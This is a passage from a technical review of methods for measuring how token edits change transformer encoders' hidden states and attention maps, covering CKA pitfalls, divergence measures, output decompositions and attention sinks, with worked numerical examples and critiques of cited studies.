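Small sets cause a different problem by inflating linear CKA. Two matrices of independent random noise with 12 rows and 768 columns have a linear CKA of about 0.98, because random vectors with so many coordinates are all nearly perpendicular, which gives both matrices almost the same pattern of similarities between rows. The inflation is smaller for hidden states, which are much less spread out than noise, but a high CKA over one short sentence is still weak evidence of similarity. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used a corrected estimator whose value does not depend on the number of rows. Combining such an estimator with many sentences is more reliable.

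A low CKA can be misleading too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one copies a set of states and moves some of them a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}},$$

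where S is either the group that moved or the group that stayed, ρ is its share of the states, $\bar x_S$ is its mean in the original set and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the states effectively use. Applied to the twelve-token sentence, with only the edited word moving far away, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/11. If that word's state had average length to begin with and the effective dimension is 4, CKA falls to about 0.18, although eleven of the twelve states haven't moved at all.

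Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a network that classifies small images. They moved a group of its internal representations without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, while a single linear classifier still labelled both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained the network to change its CKA values. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. So CKA can change a lot while the network's behaviour hardly changes. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise also lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

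Chan and colleagues accounted for this problem when they compared clean and perturbed hidden states in the decoder GPT-2. They ranked coordinates by their variance in the clean run and removed the top five from both runs before computing CKA. CKA generally fell as the share of edited text rose from 5% to 50%, and it was lowest for character noise and typos. Some of that drop must come from misaligned tokens. Removing coordinates is also only a partial fix, because a ranking based on the clean run misses any other coordinate along which a single position moves far only in the perturbed run.

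For comparing two runs of the same encoder, the distances between matched hidden states at each layer are a better main measure than CKA. CKA is a useful supplement for testing whether a type of edit preserves the arrangement of a whole collection of sentences.

### Layer profiles of BERT

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to combine these tools for BERT, but its similarity measurements don't show how changed tokens affect hidden states. The paper tests BERT, GPT-2 and T5 with eight kinds of edit, including dropping nouns, changing characters and appending irrelevant words. It also reports layer-by-layer CKA and STIR, a related measure of whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another, but it uses both to compare each pretrained model with its fine-tuned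 version. For CKA, the researchers averaged each sentence's hidden states into one vector and compared 100 such vectors at each layer. Similarity fell toward the last layers because fine-tuning had changed how the models represented the same sentences.

In a separate analysis, they found that edits affected BERT's first and last layers most and its middle layers less, while appended words mainly affected the lower layers. On the STS-B sentence pairs, fine-tuned BERT kept 99% of its correlation with human ratings when they appended words, 58% when they changed characters and 56% when they dropped nouns. There is little reason to expect edits this different to share one typical profile.

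Conti and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the comparison described here. They used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and replaced one token at a time with its nearest neighbour. For each of 500 reviews, they selected the five tokens whose replacement moved the input embeddings least. These were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. They then computed the Euclidean distance between the original and the perturbed review at every layer. The average distance rose with depth but fell at the last layer, and the variation between reviews also grew.

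Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which they think turns the last layer into something like a classifier. This is plausible, since replacing a comma shouldn't change the verdict on a film. But they did not run the same test on BERT before fine-tuning. The fall could also come from a smaller learned scale in the last normalization, which would shrink every distance in that layer, including distances between unrelated reviews. Measuring relative distances, or comparing the distances with those between unrelated reviews, would distinguish the two explanations.

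The rise also has several possible causes. The distance appears to be computed over all the tokens of a review together, and only one token differs at the input, while all of them differ in later layers. If each of 200 tokens moves by only 0.1, the combined distance is 1.4. Replacements chosen for an unusually small shift at the input will also tend to have more typical shifts in later layers, which alone makes the profile steeper.

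They also looked up the vocabulary token nearest, by cosine similarity, to the hidden state of "ashamed" in one review. It was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9 and the separator token from layer 10 onward. They take this to suggest that information from different tokens mixes with depth. However, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single coordinate supplies over 80% of BERT's average cosine similarity in layers 10 and 11. The fine-tuned model may differ, but the switch to the separator could partly be an artefact of that coordinate. Repeating the search with standardized states would show whether it is.

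### When a rising profile means amplification

Researchers often call a rising profile amplification, because the layers enlarge a small initial difference. The most detailed example comes from vision transformers, encoders that treat image patches as tokens. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) took 500 images from 100 classes and altered each one very slightly so that its final representation would match that of an unrelated target image. They then compared the classification token's hidden state in the original and altered images across the 12 layers (0 to 11). The cosine similarity between the two was high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and fell sharply in layers 9 to 11, while the similarity to the target rose.

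Islam and colleagues plotted the similarity between the original and target images alongside the profile, which gives it a proper baseline. They conclude that the network amplifies subtle early changes. But their attack keeps the change to the image small while altering it until its final representation is close to the target's, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 as one stopping condition. This procedure selects for profiles that start near 1 and end near the level of unrelated images. The experiment therefore shows that some tiny changes grow enormously, but not that a typical small change does.

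The same study compared individual image patches and found that the sums after the residual connection stayed more similar than the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, even in late layers. This makes sense because the sum includes everything from earlier layers, much of which is the same in both runs. A profile of hidden states can therefore show little change while the blocks' own outputs already differ a lot.

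To claim amplification, one should at least show that the relative distance grows. In the example where the distance rose from 2 to 6, the relative distance shrank by a quarter. The growth should also appear at a single position, to rule out the change spreading to more tokens as the cause.

A stronger test is to inject a difference of known size partway through the network and measure how it changes in later layers. *The Shape of Noise*, a 2026 framework for vision models, includes such injections and describes patterns of amplification and suppression that depend on the architecture. The size of the difference also seems to matter. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations in language models in connection with pruning, the removal of weights to make a model smaller. They report that small perturbations grew in all layers, while the network partly absorbed large ones. If that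 carries over to changed tokens in encoders, which is far from certain, a synonym could show a steeper profile than a nonsense word and still move the embedding less.

An injection for the example sentence would add a vector to the clean run's hidden state at position 9 after, say, layer 4. Adding the actual difference between "next" and "last" gives one profile, and adding a random vector of the same length gives another. If both differences grow equally, the later layers enlarge any difference of that size. If only the actual difference grows, its direction matters. Random vectors are unlike anything the model normally computes, so the difference produced by another ordinary word at position 9 is a fairer comparison.

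Measuring how far hidden states diverge at every layer, and not only where they first diverge, can be useful even when the cause of the growth is unclear. *Fragile Reasoning* tested three decoder models on 677 school mathematics problems and found that harmless rewordings, such as changed names, flipped between 29% and 45% of the answers. In two of the three models, an index of how much the runs diverge from layer to layer predicted these failures better than the layer where they first diverged.

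Even true amplification isn't necessarily a fault. "Last week" and "next week" place the party in the past and the future, so a good encoder should represent the whole sentence differently when that one word changes. The layers where hidden states move most also aren't necessarily the ones that cause the shift in the embedding.

### How local attention delays a change

In an encoder with local attention, the distance at some positions can be zero because the change could not yet have reached them. ModernBERT's 128-token window extends 64 tokens to either side of each position, so a changed token can affect positions up to 64 places away after one local layer, 128 after two, and so on. With only local layers, a position 300 tokens from the edit would have identical hidden states in both runs until the fifth layer.

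A global layer removes this limit, so the order of the layers matters. In ModernBERT's released code, the first layer of every three is global, so all positions can differ from layer 1 on. But in a long document, distant positions may pay very little attention to the changed token in that first layer, and any larger effects on its neighbours can spread at most 128 places before the next global layer. The profile of a distant position may then stay nearly flat through the two local layers and jump at the next global one. The layout of the network can cause this jump by itself, even if that layer does nothing special with the edited word.

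For long inputs, it helps to group the unchanged positions by their distance from the edit, such as up to 64 tokens, 65 to 128, and beyond, and to mark the global layers on the plot. A control edit at the same position can affect exactly the same positions at each layer. If its profile shows the same jump, the attention pattern is the likely reason, and only the remaining difference between the two profiles depends on the choice of token.

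## Measuring how attention maps change

A layer profile shows at which layers the hidden states of two runs diverge, but not what the attention heads did differently there. Attention divergence is a number that measures how much a head's attention map differs between the clean run and the perturbed run. Several formulas for it are in common use, and for the same pair of maps, one can give a large value while another gives zero. Much of this disagreement arises because some formulas compare the rows of the maps, some compare the columns, and others compare the weights without their positions.

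### Rows, columns and histograms

Suppose a head attends over three positions, and replacing a token changes only the first row of its map:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, clean | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Row 1, perturbed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Row 2, both runs | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Row 3, both runs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Received attention, clean | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
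| Received attention, perturbed | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Position 1 has moved 0.3 of its attention from itself to position 3. The weights in a row are never negative and sum to 1, so each row is a probability distribution over positions, and we can compare rows using standard measures for distributions.

The useful measure of a column is its sum, which is the total attention that the position receives. Each row sums to 1, so the column sums for a text of n tokens add up to n and their average is 1 at any length. This makes 1 a natural reference value. A column is not a distribution over positions, because the weights are normalized within each row. Dividing a column by its sum gives a distribution over the positions that the attention comes from, but it discards the total, so a position that gets 0.3 from every row would look the same as one that gets 0.003 from every row.

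Column sums matter most in the last layer of an encoder that averages its hidden states. With $c_j=\sum_i A_{ij}$ for the attention that position j receives, the average of a head's weighted sums is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}v_j=\sum_j\frac{c_j}{n}\,v_j .$$

The head's direct contribution to the average therefore depends on the map only through its column sums, although the feed-forward block and the final normalization still act on each position separately. If the embedding is the first position's hidden state, only the first row of each last-layer map affects it. In earlier layers, any row can affect it.

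A histogram pools the weights of many positions or heads and counts how often each size occurs. It doesn't show where the attention went, so the two runs in the table above have identical histograms, since their nine weights are the same numbers in a different order. Histograms are good for checking whether a few large weights dominate. Chen and colleagues built theirs from the added token's column when they compared sticky and normal tokens.

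### Comparing two rows

Write p for the clean row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q for the perturbed row (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The simplest measure is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_j|p_j-q_j| ,$$

which is the share of attention that moved, here 0.3. It runs from 0 to 1.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the ratios between the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}=0.5\ln 2.5+0.3\ln 1+0.2\ln 0.4=0.275 .$$

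The value is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Swapping p and q usually changes it, but here it stays the same only because the two rows are mirror images of each other.

KL is very sensitive to tiny weights because it uses the ratio between the old and new weights. Suppose a row has only two weights, and the smaller one falls from 0.01 to 0.00001. KL is then 0.059, more than a fifth of its value in the main example, although only 1% of the attention moved, compared with 30% in that example. If a weight falls to exactly zero, KL is infinite, as *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) points out for attention that skips some positions. This can happen in ModernBERT's local layers, where an inserted token may push one word outside another's window.

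The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both rows with their average $m=\frac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

Here m is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and both KL terms are 0.066, so JS is also 0.066. Swapping the rows doesn't change JS. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, in nats and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so a JS value is hard to interpret unless the base is known. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), a study of decoders, prefers JS to KL because KL has no upper limit, so a few positions with tiny probabilities can dominate a sentence's score and make layers hard to compare.

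JS gives small changes less weight than total variation does, and its value is not a share of attention. If position 1 moved only 0.15 of its attention to position 3, total variation would halve, but JS would fall to 0.017, about a quarter of its earlier value. An average of JS over many rows therefore depends mostly on the rows that changed a lot.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the attention moved. It is the smallest total of weight times distance needed to turn one row into the other. For positions in a line it equals

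$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\Big| ,$$

which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because 0.3 of the attention moved two places. A move to the neighbouring position would have given 0.3, while the other three measures ignore the distance altogether. The Wasserstein distance can thus separate a local shift from a long-range one. However, the number of tokens between two words says little about how different their roles are. *Attributing Response to Context* raises a related objection about a decoder's output tokens, namely that any fixed table of distances ignores how a token's meaning depends on its context and on the layer.

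One can also compute a Wasserstein distance between two histograms of weights by sorting each set and averaging the differences between corresponding weights. Here both sets are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after sorting, so the distance is 0. The same two rows could therefore have a reported Wasserstein distance of 0.6 or 0, depending on whether a paper compared positions or weights.

| Measure | Value for the two rows | Maximum with three positions |
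|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.3 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.275 nats | no limit |
| JS divergence | 0.066 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Wasserstein over positions | 0.6 | 2 |
| Wasserstein between histograms | 0 | 0.44 |
| Change in entropy | 0 | 1.10 nats |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret and a good default for matched rows. JS is a reasonable alternative, especially for comparing results with published values.

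### Entropy

The last line of the table concerns attention entropy, which measures how widely a single row spreads its attention:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j .$$

The entropy of an attention row is 0 when all the attention goes to one position and ln n when it is spread equally over n positions. Both example rows have an entropy of 1.03 nats, even though nearly a third of the attention moved. A change in entropy shows that attention became broader or narrower, but attention can also move between positions without changing the entropy.

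Because the maximum grows with the length of the text, one should divide entropy by ln n before comparing inputs of different lengths. Chan and colleagues did so for the heads of GPT-2, a decoder. Tsuji and colleagues, also working with decoders, used the KL divergence between a row and the uniform distribution, divided by the logarithm of the row's length. This is the same information in another form, since

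$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathrm{uniform})}{\ln n}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\ln n}.$$

They computed this score for every head on text with typos, then subtracted the larger of the head's two scores for the correct spelling, unsplit and split, as they had done for neurons. The heads that stood out most had negative results, meaning they spread their attention more widely when there was a typo. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads repair typos by drawing on a broad context. But subtracting the larger of two noisy scores pulls the result below zero even if typos have no effect, and the average over all heads was only about −0.003 to −0.005 in their ten models. A few heads were far more negative, so the effect may still be real.

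They also switched off the 1.5% of heads whose scores differed most. In the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on text with typos from 0.93 to 0.81, but switching off the same number of random heads lowered it further, to 0.76. The selected heads mattered more than random ones only in the smallest Gemma 2 model. So the heads whose attention changes most aren't reliably the ones that affect the result most.

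Entropy can also rise simply because something disturbed the model. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), rotating the hidden states of Pythia-410M, a small decoder, raised average attention entropy from 1.03 to 1.16, while changing their length by a matched amount raised it only to 1.06. This difference did not appear in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, so the pattern may be specific to one model.

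### Rows with an inserted token

Inserting a token adds an entry to every row of the attention map, so the clean and perturbed rows differ in length. Padding the clean row with a zero would make the lengths equal, but the comparison would then mix the attention that the new token receives with any shift of attention among the original tokens.

Suppose someone inserts a token between positions 2 and 3, and the first row becomes (0.40, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16), where 0.20 is the weight on the new token. All three original weights have fallen, but removing the new entry and dividing the rest by 0.8 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the same as in the clean run. This happens when an insertion leaves the scores between the original tokens unchanged, because the larger softmax denominator shrinks all their weights by the same factor. If the row had become (0.16, 0.24, 0.20, 0.40) instead, the same steps would give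 (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), a total variation distance of 0.3 from the clean row.

It is therefore best to report two numbers for each row. The first is α, the weight on the inserted token. The second is the divergence between the clean row and the renormalized row $\tilde q_j=q_j/(1-\alpha)$, with j running over the original tokens only. For KL taken from the clean to the perturbed row, the two parts add up exactly:

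$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\ln(1-\alpha)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde q).$$

In the opposite direction KL is infinite, because the clean row gives the new token no weight.

Skipping the renormalization can be seriously misleading. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* proves that if one drops some entries from a row and rescales the others, the JS divergence between the two rows depends only on the share of attention dropped. A pure insertion is the same operation in reverse, and the divergence works out as

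$$\mathrm{JS}=\ln 2+\tfrac12\big[(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)-(2-\alpha)\ln(2-\alpha)\big].$$

For α = 0.2 this is 0.075 nats, more than the 0.066 nats in the main example, even though no attention has moved between the original tokens.

Renormalization can exaggerate small changes when the new token receives nearly all the attention. If its share α is 0.98, the original tokens split the remaining 0.02, and rescaling can make a trivial rearrangement among them look large. Multiplying the total variation of the renormalized row by 1 − α expresses the change as a share of all the attention.

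The inserted token's row has no corresponding row in the clean map. One can compare it with the row of a control token inserted at the same place, or leave it out. For a deletion, one instead removes the deleted token's entry from the clean row and renormalizes that row. If a word splits into more pieces, merging them makes renormalization unnecessary.

A coarser solution is to group the tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for text-generating models in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* They divide the source and the output into segments, such as clauses, and use JS to compare how the output segments distribute their attention over the source segments in the two runs. Segments are easier to match than tokens when the edit is a paraphrase, but the comparison misses any shift of attention within a segment. Li and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic and don't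 claim that it causally explains the output.

### Averaging over heads

Averaging the attention maps across heads in each layer before comparing the runs can hide opposite changes. Suppose one head's row changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) while another's changes the other way. Their average is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) in both runs, so the comparison shows no change, even though each head moved 0.3 of its attention. The changes may not cancel inside the model, because the two heads have different value vectors and output matrices.

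The error always goes in the same direction. For H heads with clean rows $p_a$ and perturbed rows $q_a$,

$$D\Big(\frac1H\sum_a p_a,\;\frac1H\sum_a q_a\Big)\;\le\;\frac1H\sum_a D(p_a,q_a)$$

holds when D is total variation, KL or JS. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this inequality for the averaged outputs of several models, and the mathematics is the same for heads. Averaging the maps first can only lower the measured change, so one should compute the divergence for each head and row, and average afterwards.

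*Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) measures how fine-tuning changes attention in BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, computed the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between matching rows of each head's attention map, then averaged over rows, heads and examples to get one value per layer. For natural language inference, sentiment and paraphrase detection, attention hardly changed in the lower and middle layers but changed drastically in the last ones.

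Hao and colleagues compared two models on the same text. Their formula also works unchanged for comparing one model on two texts, which is what explaining an embedding shift requires. Their finding about the last layers does not apply here, because a changed token can alter attention in any layer, including the first.

They also fine-tuned the model twice on the same data with different random seeds, and on the two larger datasets attention again differed most in the last layers. Some of the change in those layers was therefore arbitrary rather than required by the task. Control edits similarly help identify arbitrary change when comparing two inputs. In the same study, SVCCA, a distance based on correlations, showed clear changes in the hidden states of the middle layers, where attention had stayed much the same. Hidden states can therefore change a lot without large changes in attention.

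Averaging the divergences can also hide a large change in a single head. If one of a layer's 12 heads has a JS divergence of 0.24 and the others have 0, the layer's average is only 0.02. A grid with one cell per head and layer keeps such a head visible. For the same reason, it makes sense to report the edited token's row separately.

### An unlikely word's attention to itself

Averaging over heads and comparing weights without regard to their positions both affect the conclusions that Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri draw in *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers* (2023). They took 20,285 example sentences from WordNet and replaced one word in each with a much less likely one. The average probability under BERT was 0.66 for the original words and 0.10 for the replacements. They then averaged each layer's heads into one map and compared the attention weight from the word's position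 to itself, on the map's diagonal, before and after the replacement.

They conclude that an unexpected word attends less to itself and more to its context, particularly in the higher layers. In the layers they highlight, the drop was large for three of the five encoders: from 0.124 to 0.043 in the base version of RoBERTa, from 0.134 to 0.046 in the large version, and from 0.132 to 0.051 in XLM-R, a multilingual model. For BERT they highlight layer 9, with a modest fall from 0.075 to 0.063. The full results for BERT, with layers numbered from 0, are less uniform:

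| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| Unlikely word | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.045 |

The word's attention to itself fell in the first two and the last three layers but rose in the seven layers between. In RoBERTa's base version, it rose in layers 8 to 10 and fell sharply only in layer 11. The word's attention to itself thus fell in the final layer of both models, but not throughout the higher layers. Each value is an average over all of a layer's heads, so a small change may hide larger opposite changes in individual heads.

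Ruscio and colleagues also claim that the attention taken away from the word spreads uniformly over the rest of the sentence. They compared the weights on the other positions before and after the replacement using a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger than those in another. They found no significant difference (p-values around 0.5), but the test doesn't take into account which position each weight belongs to. If the weights on three other words changed from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), before any rescaling, the test would show no difference. The result is therefore as compatible with a complete rearrangement of the weights as with uniform spreading. Removing the word's own entry from each row, renormalizing, and computing the total variation between the rows would have tested the claim properly.

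The replacements also changed the meaning of the sentences, and the study has no control that replaces the original word with an equally likely one. Some of the drop could therefore come from the mere fact that a word was replaced.

### Difference maps beside hidden-state distances

A difference map shows how attention changed for each pair of words, which a single number per head can't. It is the perturbed map minus the clean one, cell by cell, after their positions are matched. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) used difference maps together with hidden-state distances to study how BERT represents a sentence in which two neighbouring words have been swapped.

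After a swap such as "at the" to "the at", they exchanged the two words' rows and columns in the perturbed map so that each cell referred to the same pair of words as in the original, then took the absolute difference in each cell. Since the swap occurs at a different place in each sentence, they aligned the maps on the swapped words before averaging over sentences. The changes were concentrated around the swapped pair and spread only slightly to other words in higher layers.

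Mohebbi and colleagues also computed the cosine distance between each word's hidden states in the two versions of the sentence. Across the layers, the distances for the swapped words tracked the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to detect sentences with swapped words from the averaged hidden states. The classifier did well in the upper half of the network. They infer that BERT encodes the odd word order in the hidden states of the swapped words, and that changes in the heads' attention patterns cause this.

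The first inference is well supported, but the maps don't fully support the second. Each cell shows the length of the vector that one position contributes to another, after all of a layer's heads are added together. This length depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, so a cell can change a lot even when the attention weights stay the same. This could happen here because BERT's input embeddings depend on position, so the swapped words' queries, keys and value vectors all differ before any attention takes place. A second difference map, made from the attention weights alone, would show whether they had changed too.

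Their example map of these changes is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it shows where the largest change is but not how large it is. Even a trivial edit therefore produces a bright spot. Using one fixed scale for the edit and its control avoids this problem.

In another experiment they swapped whole clauses, turning "the glass broke and i cut myself" into "i cut myself and the glass broke". In 9,883 such sentences, the hidden state of "and" or "but" moved much more than those of the other words. This may be partly because the conjunction got new neighbours on both sides, while most words kept theirs. The experiment did not include difference maps for these sentences, but the same re-ordering of rows and columns would work. If the conjunction's row changed much more than the others, redistributed attention would plausibly explain its shift. If its row stayed nearly the same, the shift would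 have to come mainly from changes in the vectors that the heads copy, or from the feed-forward blocks.

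## Separating where a head looks from what it reads

Changing a token can alter both a head's attention weights and the value vectors it copies, and the two changes can partly cancel. Simple algebra separates their effects.

### Splitting the change in a head's output

Take one position in one head. Let A be that position's row of attention weights in the clean run and V the matrix of value vectors, one row per token, so that the head's weighted sum is AV. Let A′ and V′ be the same quantities in the perturbed run, with the positions matched. Writing A′ as A + (A′ − A) and V′ as V + (V′ − V), then multiplying out, gives

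$$A'V'-AV=\underbrace{(A'-A)V}_{\text{attention term}}+\underbrace{A(V'-V)}_{\text{value term}}+\underbrace{(A'-A)(V'-V)}_{\text{joint term}}.$$

The attention term is the change in the head's output from using the new attention weights with the old values. The value term is the change from using the new values with the old weights. The joint term is nonzero only where both weights and values change. The three terms add up exactly to the total change in the head's output, however large the changes are.

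Suppose a head attends to two positions whose values are single numbers. In the clean run, the attention weights are A = (0.5, 0.5) and the values are V = (2, 0). In the perturbed run, they are A′ = (0.9, 0.1) and V′ = (1, 0).

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 0 | 0.8 |
| Value | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 | −0.5 |
| Joint | 0.4 × (−1) − 0.4 × 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 − 1 | −0.1 |

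Four tenths of the attention moved to the first position, but the value there halved, so the output hardly changed.

The joint term depends on both causes. Adding it to the attention term gives 0.4 for attention and −0.5 for values, while adding it to the value term gives 0.8 and −0.9. Splitting it equally gives 0.6 and −0.7. An equal split treats the two runs alike, so it is sensible when one needs only two numbers, but a large joint term is worth reporting separately.

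In a real head, each term is a vector. Multiplying the terms by the head's slice of $W^O$ turns them into parts of the head output, which still add up exactly. Their lengths generally don't add up, because the vectors can point in different directions. Measuring how far each term extends along one fixed direction, such as the direction in which the hidden state moved, gives numbers that do.

The changes in a row's weights sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every value vector leaves the attention term as it was. Only the differences between value vectors matter. The attention term can be no longer than the total variation distance between the rows times the largest distance between two clean value vectors, which in the example is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Attention can therefore move between positions with similar value vectors without much effect. (In a text of more than 65 tokens, some changes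 to the weights leave a sum of 64-component value vectors exactly the same, which is one reason to doubt that attention weights explain an output.)

When "next" replaces "last" in the example sentence, only position 9 has a new value vector in the first layer. The value term at "week" is the clean attention weight on "last" times the difference between the two words' value vectors. In later layers every value vector differs, so the split is harder to interpret. A large value term in layer 5 may result entirely from a change in attention in layer 2, and checking this requires rerunning the model with some attention weights or value vectors frozen.

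### Inserting copies of a token

An inserted token has no matching value vector in the clean run, so it needs its own formula. The simplest case is a first layer in which an edit inserts n copies of a token and nothing else changes. For one position that reads from the others, let

- s be its score with the inserted token,
- Z be the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the original tokens, which is the clean softmax denominator,
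- v be the inserted token's value vector, and
- o be the clean weighted sum of value vectors.

The copies add $ne^s$ to the denominator, so their total weight is

$$a=\frac{n\,e^{s}}{Z+n\,e^{s}} .$$

All the original weights shrink by the factor $Z/(Z+ne^s)$, which is 1 − a, and the original tokens' contribution falls from o to (1 − a)o. The copies contribute av. The new weighted sum is (1 − a)o + av, so the output moves by

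$$a\,(v-o).$$

For Z = 10 the total weight a is:

| | One copy | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| $e^s$ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| $e^s$ = 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

If ten original tokens each have a score of 0, then Z = 10. A token with $e^s$ = 1 gets as much attention as each original token, and one with $e^s$ = 5 gets five times as much. Eight copies together get less than eight times the weight of a single copy because the total weight can't exceed 1.

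If v lies close to the output o, the output barely changes even when the weight a is 0.80. The output can also change a lot when the divergence between the renormalized rows is zero.

Replacing a word works like deleting it and then inserting another. Let r be the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, let a and v be the old word's attention weight and value vector, and let a′ and v′ be the new word's. If nothing else changes, the output moves by a′(v′ − r) − a(v − r). So a new word with the same value vector as the old one can still move the output if it receives more attention.

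Some of these assumptions can fail even in the first layer, because an insertion also shifts the positions of later tokens. In BERT this shift changes those tokens' queries, keys and values, while in T5 and ModernBERT it changes only some of the scores. The copies may also have different scores because they are at different positions. If so, $ne^s$ becomes the sum of their individual $e^s$ terms, and v becomes the average of their value vectors weighted by those terms.

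From the second layer on, the assumption that nothing else changes fails for nearly every token. The original tokens' hidden states already contain something of the inserted one, so their queries, keys and values have all changed. An exact formula is still available:

$$o'-o=a\,(v'-o)+(1-a)(\tilde o-o).$$

Here a is the measured weight on the copies, v′ is the weighted average of their value vectors in that layer, and õ is the perturbed run's weighted sum over the original tokens alone, with their weights renormalized. The part with v′ is what the head reads directly from the copies. The part with õ comes from changes among the original tokens, and the three-term split applies to it.

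### Large weights on short value vectors

How much a head attends to a token and how much it reads from that token differ most at attention sinks. A sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.04. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, five times as long.

A change in attention to a sink can matter when the attention moves to a word with a long value vector, because a head that was contributing almost nothing can then have a large effect. If 0.3 of the attention moves from this sink to the word, the word's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Moving the same 0.3 to another sink with an equally short value vector changes the output by at most 0.03.

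Attention sinks are common in text encoders. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes heads in BERT that concentrate on the classification token in early layers, the separator in middle layers, and full stops and commas in late layers. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT to measure how much each head takes from a token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies, measured after the output matrix is applied. Special tokens and punctuation had large weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the copied vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended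 to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for punctuation and −0.06 for all other tokens.

There is no agreed definition of a sink. Su and colleagues require a sink to receive much attention and carry little information. They identify sinks by received attention far above the average, and give 1,000 times the average as an example threshold. Received attention averages 1 and can't exceed the number of tokens, so no token could meet that threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, which includes most encoder inputs. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, define a sink by its attention alone and leave open what a head reads from it. Their definition is the better starting point for comparing two runs because it doesn't assume that the sink is harmless.

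### Why sinks form

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its attention somewhere, and a token with a short value vector makes that harmless. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, a model must return the average of the preceding token vectors when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost without error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it attended to ordinary tokens at those positions, it could return zero only by shrinking their value vectors to zero, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. In a model with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink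 in at least one layer at some position.

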